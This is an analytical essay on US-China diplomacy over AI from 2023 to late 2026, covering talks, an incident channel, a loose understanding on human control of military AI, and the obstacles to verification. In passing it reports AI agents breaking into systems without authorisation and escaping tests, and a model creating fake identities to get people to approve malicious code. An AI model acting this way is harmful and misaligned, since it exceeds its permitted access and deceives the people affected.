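In November 2023 the United States and China both signed a declaration at the AI safety summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. It warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or not. This is the closest the two governments have come to jointly endorsing the scientists' warning. But the declaration doesn't estimate how likely such harm is, and the signatories promised only to study the risks together and develop their own policies.

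The United States and China have seldom signed the same document on AI risk since 2023. China took part in the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 but didn't sign the ministers' statement. The United States refused to sign the Paris summit's statement in February 2025, which China did sign. A year later, neither country signed a declaration on military AI at a conference in Spain. They have cooperated more easily at the UN, where each backed the other's General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024, but those resolutions are not binding and don't cover military uses.

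Two weeks after Bletchley, President Biden and President Xi met near San Francisco, at the summit where Kissinger and Allison had hoped they would discuss AI. Xinhua's two-sentence report, *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), says the two leaders agreed to set up talks on AI between their governments.

The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the newsletter Geopolitechs, a Chinese foreign ministry official co-chaired them with State Department and White House officials, and other ministries and agencies sent representatives. The Chinese government called the exchange professional and constructive, and said it wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. It also complained about American restrictions on Chinese AI, while the White House complained about Chinese misuse of the technology. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China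 AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* found no joint statement, cooperation project or new rules from the talks. The two governments agreed to hold a second round, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, but more than two years passed before they held another AI dialogue.

At their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to both governments. This is the most precise position on AI that the two countries have expressed together, and it rules out letting AI make that decision.

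The promise was also easy to make, because the United States had adopted the same policy for itself in 2022 and Xi had no obvious reason to want a machine to make that decision for him. To check the promise, an inspector would need to examine command software that neither country would show to a rival. The promise also allows a president to rely entirely on an AI system to tell him whether missiles are on their way, as long as he makes the final decision.

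### A dialogue under the trade negotiators

President Trump visited Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that Trump and Xi had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI, and the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed this on 19 May (Malay Mail, 2026). Biden and Xi had agreed to much the same thing in 2023, so this was mostly a restart.

Diplomats and technology officials had led the Geneva talks, but discussions of AI were now coordinated mainly by the two countries' trade negotiators, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, which cites Reuters. The analysis predicted that the dialogue would lean towards trade-related subjects such as export controls. The first session took place in September, during the eighth round of trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). Around the same time,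 the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published a list of results. The American list is The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes. The Chinese list appears in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) and on the website of the State Council, China's cabinet. On AI the two texts are nearly identical, with these differences:

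| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| What the channel is for | SI incidents | AI incidents |

The White House said the two countries had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese list does not include this and uses "AI" throughout. According to the White House, Trump signed an executive order on 29 September to replace "artificial intelligence" with his preferred term.

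The difference in meaning is harmless for a hotline, since both sides know what they are talking about, but it could cause problems in a treaty. Hinton and Bengio want to prohibit a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet, but a ban on "super intelligence", as the US government now uses the term, would cover every chatbot.

Neither government has defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear what would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would tell the other. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network, Beijing would presumably expect a call. It is much less clear whether Washington would report an agent that escaped from a test and attacked only American computers, although that incident might be the better warning of what could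 happen next.

A government also can't report what it doesn't know. During the Cold War, the governments at both ends of the hotline controlled their own missiles. When an AI agent escapes, a company will often find out first, and it may have commercial reasons to delay telling anyone. The channel will therefore work only as well as companies' reporting to their own governments.

The Chinese list adds that the two countries' armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. The memorandum isn't specifically about AI, but officers would probably need to contact each other if an AI system did something that looked like an attack.

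### What happened in November

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected that in the next stage the two countries would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is very close to what Sheehan recommends. But Bessent didn't say whether the incident channel was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

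It is unclear whether a separate session of the dialogue took place. English-language reports from the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen describe a conversation between Trump and Xi on 19 November, but no meeting of AI officials and no exchange of testing methods. Officials may have met without announcing it. The Korea Times had suggested in September that the "next exchange" might mean the leaders' meeting. If so, the two governments kept their promise as part of a discussion that lasted about an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

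The only new commitment from Shenzhen became public when Bessent described it on CNBC the next day. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he describes it in three ways:

- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".
- Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

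These promises differ in how much human involvement they require. The strictest would require a human to take part when a drone picks a single target, while the loosest would let a general approve an offensive and leave every later decision to software. Even a ban on autonomy in major actions depends on what counts as major and how much a human has to do. For example, an officer who has four seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved but isn't exercising much judgement.

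China's account is vaguer still. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. He could easily have meant military AI, but the account doesn't specify that. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included the understanding. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be involved* adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

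Trump and Xi did issue a written declaration with President Putin that day, stating that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). Reagan and Gorbachev first agreed on that sentence in 1985, so diplomats didn't have to negotiate new wording. A line about military AI would have required them to choose among Bessent's three versions.

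Both armed forces also have reasons to prefer a vague promise. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its adversaries. In September the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. An army that waits for human decisions may lose to one that doesn't, so each side will want to know that the other is also waiting.

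Unlike the dialogue and the incident channel, the Shenzhen understanding concerns the use of a weapon, so it falls within the usual definition of arms control. If both sides mean it, they share an interest in restraint. But they have not defined what the understanding restricts, and they have no way to check compliance and no agreed response to a violation.

### What each government refuses

Trump told reporters after the summit that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails". He also said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations", but he would oppose any that destroyed trillions of dollars of value, Frudd reports. In September, Trump had been reluctant to add any guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, so this was a slight shift. His view of the competition hasn't changed, and he said at the same press conference that "whoever wins SI wins".

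It is hard to reassure a leader who believes this. In the worked example, a state needs far more confidence in its rival's restraint when being left behind would do it great harm. Trump's remark suggests that he thinks it would, and he hasn't said how he weighs that harm against the risk of losing control.

Trump's administration is firmer about international bodies. VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". Michael Kratsios, his chief science adviser, welcomed dialogue with China but said it must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. This rules out the agency modelled on the IAEA that Kissinger and Allison wanted, at least while Trump is president. China takes roughly the opposite position and wants the UN at the centre. The two governments would therefore have to agree on both a limit and who should supervise it.

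Trump doesn't object to arms control in general. At the September summit he argued for arms-control negotiations between the United States, Russia and China, according to Indian Defense News' *US–China Seal $30 Billion Tariff Truce, Launch Super-Intelligence Talks* (2026). He seems to think the United States already has enough nuclear weapons and is winning the AI race.

Beijing has also rejected a slowdown. Chinese officials and state media called the American companies' proposals a Cold War tactic in September, and also accused Amodei of fearmongering to preserve the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump dismissed fears of extinction as a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China. Each government thus suspected that warnings about a shared danger were meant to benefit the other.

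Export controls on chips give China some grounds for that suspicion. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. On the day Bessent announced the military understanding, he defended the restrictions, called Chinese models "dangerous", and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

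The two countries are also quarrelling over American companies' claims that Chinese developers train their models on the output of American ones. OpenAI made this accusation against DeepSeek in January 2025. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that intellectual property protection would be near the top of the agenda in September, alongside the risks of frontier AI. China's official press sees these complaints as part of a campaign. In June, People's Daily Online (2026) accused American companies and politicians of smearing the Chinese AI industry and putting up barriers to cooperation. Only weeks earlier, the Communist Party's main newspaper had called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States (Tian, *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*).

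This dispute would make inspections harder to negotiate. American companies would see Chinese inspections as another way for China to copy their models. China might fear that the United States would use what American inspectors learned to tighten the chip controls.

### Similar fears, different rules

The two countries name many of the same dangers. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, now at version 3.0, comes from a standards committee that works with the country's internet regulator. The second version, published in September 2025, warned that AI could help people make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that AI systems might escape human control. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have policies for testing their models for these kinds of dangers.

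A shared list of risks is useful because officials can begin by comparing tests instead of arguing about whether the danger exists. But the framework is guidance, and it could be issued without stating how likely each risk is or what China would give up to avoid it. The American companies also largely set their own policies and can rewrite them.

The two governments also regulate AI differently. China requires companies to register many AI services and test them before release, partly to keep out political content that the Communist Party forbids. The US federal government has mostly left such decisions to companies. Some members of Congress want much more regulation. VOA reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

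For now, the Chinese government could probably stop one of its own developers more quickly than an American president could, despite Dodge and Hochberg's worry about unequal enforcement. But outsiders would find it harder to tell whether China had acted than whether the United States had. So before signing a limit, the United States would need new domestic law, and China would need to let outsiders see whether it was enforcing its own law.

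### Why diplomacy revived in 2026

Scientists' warnings, real incidents and summit politics could each explain why the two governments returned to AI after so long without official talks.

The timing makes it less likely that the warnings were the main cause. Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of others had been warning about extreme risk since 2023, yet the talks lapsed after Geneva. The most prominent warnings of 2026, from Coxon and Amodei, came in September, but the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had reported on 21 July that the talks were planned. Both governments also publicly attacked those warnings shortly before they agreed to the incident channel.

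Experts may still have had a quieter influence. Xi's insistence on human control resembles the language of the Chinese and Western scientists in the International Dialogues, one of whom had briefed the Politburo the year before. In June a report from Tsinghua University warned that rival powers could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for deliberate escalation. The channel the two governments agreed on three months later is meant for much the same problem. Haas describes this kind of influence, but these similarities don't prove that either leader had heard the experts' arguments, and officials could have thought of a hotline themselves.

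The September agreement looks more like a response to real incidents than to forecasts of extinction. In May the two governments had agreed only to talk. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and in September the governments added a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews cites other recent cases as background to the deal. In June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal without authorisation. In August it emerged that an Anthropic model had created fake identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. A leader who dismisses forecasts of extinction could still see the point of a phone call about incidents like these.

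The May agreement came two months before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack can't explain it. South China Morning Post (2026) reported that the rapid advance of AI had already made both countries more concerned about misuse by then. Anthropic's decision to restrict its Mythos model in April may have contributed. However, the lines on AI in the September lists don't mention any particular incident. Bessent has said the dialogue is meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, which would have been reasonable aims in any year.

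Summit politics is the explanation for the AI dialogue with the most direct evidence. Trump and Xi planned up to four meetings in 2026, and each needed results to announce. China's list from September puts AI seventh of eight items, between cooperation against drug trafficking and the arrival of two giant pandas in Atlanta. The trade negotiators ran the dialogue, and China wanted trade concessions from the United States. After the May summit, CSIS judged in *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) that Beijing was trying to forestall new tariffs and export controls. In November, an economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* gave the same reason for Xi's unusually warm welcome to Trump. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared falling behind.

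But politics doesn't explain why AI was on the list. The leaders could much more easily have announced more soybean sales. Instead, they set up an emergency channel for AI, a subject on which their officials had achieved almost nothing in 2024. Somebody in each government must have thought AI incidents were likely enough to prepare for.

Summit politics probably explains most of the timing, and incidents probably influenced what officials put in the September agreement. Scientists' influence is the hardest to measure because it would have come through briefings and private conversations that neither government publishes. Nobody outside those conversations knows how likely Trump or Xi thinks a catastrophe is, or what each believes about the other's view, and these beliefs would have to change before either could accept a limit.

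The next few months may provide better evidence, because the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 and China has threatened countermeasures against the new chip restrictions. If the two governments keep exchanging warnings about AI after a trade dispute, they probably value the channel itself. If they stop, the exchanges were probably a by-product of good relations, and a much more demanding agreement would be unlikely to survive the same dispute.
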